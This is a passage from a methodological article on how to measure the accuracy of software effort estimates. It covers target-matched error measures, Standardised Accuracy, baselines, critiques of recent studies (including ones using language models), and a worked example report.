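In the rival approach, the researcher first decides whether the model should predict the mean, the median or something else, and then uses the measure that this target optimises. Gneiting gave the general theory, and Kolassa (2020), in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, made the same case to forecasters in a commentary on a forecasting competition. The choice of target matters for effort, whose distribution is far from symmetric, because a forecast that minimises expected absolute error also minimises expected squared error only if the distribution of outcomes is symmetric (*Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts*).

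Jørgensen extends the approach to the direction of the errors. A measure of direction should be zero when the estimates are perfect for their target. The table combines this rule with the matching measures of accuracy.

| Target | Measure of accuracy | Measure of direction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effort | Mean squared residual | Mean residual, or mean of (a − p)/p |
| Median effort | MAR, or mean size of ln z | Median residual, or median of ln z |
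| Most likely effort | MMRE, if effort is roughly lognormal | No practical one |

The entry for the most likely effort comes from Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Liestøl (2022), in *When should we (not) use the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE)*. They found no practical measure of direction for this target because people usually don't know what share of projects should take less than their most likely effort.

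Squared residuals let large projects dominate, which might seem to leave anyone who wants the mean without a relative measure. But Gneiting shows that a score targets the mean if it is a Bregman function, which has the form

φ(a) − φ(p) − φ′(p) × (a − p)

where φ is any convex function, meaning one that curves upwards. Setting φ(a) = a² gives the squared residual. Setting φ(a) = −ln a gives

a/p − ln(a/p) − 1

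The error measure r − ln r − 1 depends only on r, the ratio of actual to predicted effort, so it has no units. For lognormal effort with a σ of 0.6, its expected value is 0.18 when the prediction is the mean, 0.20 when it is the median and 0.36 when it is 42% below the mean. MMRE ranks these three predictions in the opposite order.

*Forecasting and loss functions* argues that it is impractical to match the measure used to fit a model with the one used to judge it, because a forecast often has many uses. It also finds little evidence that matching them would change how forecasting methods compare. In a large empirical study, *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* finds that the average ranking of methods differs only slightly between measures.

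These findings probably don't carry over to effort estimation, because the best predictions under different measures move further apart as uncertainty grows. For a lognormal quantity with a σ of 0.1, the median is 0.5% below the mean and the best prediction for MMRE is 1.5% below it, so the choice between them hardly matters. With a σ of 0.6, they are 16% and 42% below the mean. Averaging ranks over many series also hides reversals on individual series, and an effort study may have only one data set.

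It can also be hard to find out what the target was. Jørgensen observes that "effort estimate" can mean the planned effort, the budget, the most likely effort or the median, and that software professionals often don't know which they have given. A model is easier to interpret because its fitting method implies a target. *Analyzing and interpreting software development cost estimation error* (Jørgensen, 2025) gives several reasons why a large error need not mean poor skill, including a mismatch between measure and estimate, uncertainty that no estimator could remove, and mistakes in the recorded cost.

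Naming the target is the better way to choose between models, because it justifies relying on one measure when the measures disagree. Describing a model takes more than one measure, because two models with the same MAR can have very different worst errors, and a reader who wants a different target needs other scores.

### Standardised Accuracy and the guessing baseline

No measure can show whether a MAR of 15 months is good without something to compare it with. Shepperd and MacDonell's Standardised Accuracy, or SA, compares it with random guessing:

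SA = (1 − MAR / MAR₀) × 100%

MAR₀ is the average MAR of guesses drawn at random from the other projects, typically over 1,000 runs. A perfect model has an SA of 100%, random guessing has an SA of 0%, and a model worse than guessing has a negative SA. In the ten-project example, MAR₀ is 36.7 person-months, so the original model's SA is 1 − 5.5/36.7, or 85%.

Shepperd and MacDonell applied the measure to the study of 16 telecoms projects known as the Atkinson data set. Both methods in that study, estimation by analogy and one based on regression towards the mean, did worse than guessing.

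| Method | MAR | MMRE | SA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 331.6 | 99% | −17% |
| Regression towards the mean | 291.6 | 84% | −3% |
| Random guessing (median run) | 283.0 | 86% | 0% |
| Random guessing (best 5% of runs) | 210.8 or less | 57% or less | 26% or more |

Regression towards the mean did better than analogy on all three measures, which agrees with the study's ranking. But if MMRE had been the only measure, regression towards the mean would also have seemed slightly better than guessing (84% against 86%).

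Despite the negative scores, neither method was distinguishable from guessing on these data. The MAR of a guessing run had a standard deviation of about 44, judging by the gap between the median and the best 5%. Analogy's MAR was 1.1 standard deviations above the median, and about one guessing run in seven would be at least that bad. Shepperd and MacDonell warn against concluding that the methods are poor, because the study used an unusual version of them.

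Random guessing is a weak baseline. Predicting the mean of 55 months for every project in the example ignores everything about the projects, yet it gives a MAR of 25.0 and an SA of 32% (24% if the mean leaves out the project being predicted). MAR₀ therefore doesn't converge on the result of always predicting the mean, contrary to what Shepperd and MacDonell write. With 20 or more evenly spread projects, a constant prediction would also beat 95% of guessing runs, which is their proposed test for whether a model is predicting at all. A report should include a constant prediction as a second baseline.

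Like correlation, SA can be inflated by one very large project. For the nine projects with alternating predictions of 60 and 40 months, SA is 30%. Adding a perfect prediction for a 1,000-month project raises it to 90%, because guessing produces a very large error on a project that size. SA therefore doesn't make data sets fully comparable.

Shepperd and MacDonell also report an effect size, the difference between MAR and MAR₀ divided by the standard deviation of the guessing errors. On the Desharnais data, the best of three analogy methods had an SA of 67.6% and an effect size of 0.66. They call 0.66 only a medium effect and find it sobering. But MAR₀ was 4,149 hours and the standard deviation 4,220, so even a perfect model would have scored only 0.98. SA is easier to interpret because its maximum is always 100%.

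Forecasters use similar ratios. Hyndman's *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* proposes dividing each error by the mean absolute error on the data used to build the forecast. The baseline also has to be sensible. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) criticizes machine-learning papers, some of them prize-winning, whose methods beat only unsuitable benchmarks, such as a non-seasonal model on seasonal data.

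### What recent studies report

Many recent effort studies choose their measures because earlier studies used them. *An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation* uses MAR, MMRE and PRED(50) because Fine-SE, an earlier deep-learning system, used them. The 1997 analogy study gave the same reason for using MMRE and PRED(25), and in 2025 Shepperd wrote that this "was not a strong argument". Reporting the old measures is useful for comparing results with earlier studies, and researchers can still do so while adding better measures.

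The language-model study shows what the customary set of measures can miss. On 15 stories (small pieces of planned work) from one project, another deep-learning system, Deep-SE, had the best MAR and PRED(50), while Fine-SE had the best MMRE. PRED differed by only two stories, with 8 hits against 6. The study also doesn't compare its results with guessing or predicting a constant. On the Usergrid project, the median story is worth 3 points and the standard deviation is 1.2. The average distance from the median can't exceed the standard deviation, so always predicting 3 would be off by at most 1.2 points on average over the whole project. On the 20 test stories, Fine-SE was off by 1.8 and an untuned language model by 11.3. Tuning raised that model's PRED(50) from 5% to 100%, but the untuned model was worse than a constant, and the tuned model's MAR of 0.35 is more impressive than the rise in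 PRED.

Some studies report measures that add little. *Enhancing Analogy-Based Software Effort Estimation with Firefly Algorithm Optimization* (2025) reports MMRE, MAR, the mean squared error and its square root, but the last two always rank models in the same order. *Agile Software Effort Estimation using Regression Techniques* still uses the old pass marks for MMRE and PRED(25) to judge whether a model is acceptable. It also claims a better mean squared error than earlier studies, 0.0007 against values from 17 to 718. But it rescaled effort to between 0 and 1, and the earlier figures appear to be in other units, so they can't be compared.

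*Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models* (Shetty, Balakrishnan et al., 2026) tests four language models on 16 software projects. It reports Pearson's and Spearman's correlations and how often a model puts two stories in the right order, but no measure of error size. Given no examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged a Pearson's r of 0.38, compared with 0.32 for a regression model trained on 80% of the data. Correlation is a defensible choice because story points are a relative scale that each team sets for itself. But teams also add up story points to decide how much work fits into a few weeks, and correlation can't show whether a model's totals would be usable.

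Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-5 Nano had a lower Pearson's r than the regression model but a higher Spearman's correlation. Shetty and colleagues think that these two models probably ordered the stories well but struggled with each project's scale. Predictions that were too high or too low by a constant factor can't explain the pattern, because Pearson's r ignores such factors. A few extreme predictions or a curved relationship could. A plot or a MAR would have helped to identify the cause.

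Ihsine and Ihsine (2026), in *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?*, come closest to justifying their choice of measures. They use the mean absolute value of ln z because it treats overestimates and underestimates of the same proportion equally. They add the root mean square of ln z because it matches how they fitted their models, and they choose not to rely on MMRE. On 145 projects with a recorded human estimate, that estimate was typically off by a factor of 1.27. Averaging it equally with three models' estimates raised the factor to 1.58.

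They tested each method on 100 random splits of the same projects, which overlap heavily, and corrected for the overlap. This made the standard error about 6.6 times as large as it would be if the splits were independent. Because they ran 20 tests, they also used a stricter threshold for significance. The harm from equal averaging remained significant, but a result with a p-value of 0.009 did not. On the other three data sets, combining the models lowered the average error by 1% to 9%, but none of those gains was significant even without the stricter threshold.

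### A report that serves most readers

A short report can include an error measure suited to the model's target, a measure of the direction of the errors, PRED with an interval, the worst errors, two baselines and a plot. The table shows such a report for the ten-project example, in which the 10-month project is predicted at 110 months and the model's target is the median effort.

| Item | Result |
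|---|---|
| MAR | 15.4 person-months |
| MAR of random guessing | 36.7 person-months (SA 58%) |
| MAR of always predicting 55 | 25.0 person-months |
| Direction, typical project | Median z of 1.0 (five too high, five too low) |
| Direction, total | Mean residual of −9.4 person-months (total 17% too high) |
| PRED(25) | 90% (9 of 10), 95% interval 60% to 98% |
| Worst overestimate | 110 months predicted, 10 actual |
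| Worst underestimate | 90 months predicted, 100 actual |

The usual standard error formula would give an interval for PRED of 71% to 109%, which is impossible. The interval in the table, known as the Wilson interval, contains every true hit rate h for which the observed 90% is within 1.96 standard errors:

|0.9 − h| ≤ 1.96 × √( h(1 − h) / 10 )

The plot of predicted against actual effort, with predictions rounded to the nearest 10 months, looks like this:

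```
predicted
 110 |  o
 100 |                          o
  90 |                             o
  80 |                    o
  70 |                       o
  60 |              o
  50 |                 o
  40 |           o
  30 |        o
  20 |     o
  10 |
     +--------------------------------
       10 20 30 40 50 60 70 80 90 100  actual
```

Nine points lie close to the diagonal, and the point for the 10-month project is at the top left. Anyone who saw the plot would check that prediction before reading any score and find the misplaced decimal point. The median z in the table is 1.0, so the model does not generally predict too high, and the single bad prediction accounts for all of the excess in the total.

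A company that needs the mean for its budgets should still use squared errors. The root mean square error is 32.2 months for this model and 28.7 for always predicting 55, so the model is worse than the constant by that measure, although its MAR is much better. Correcting the misplaced decimal point reduces the model's root mean square error to 6.2 months, and the model then beats the constant on both measures.
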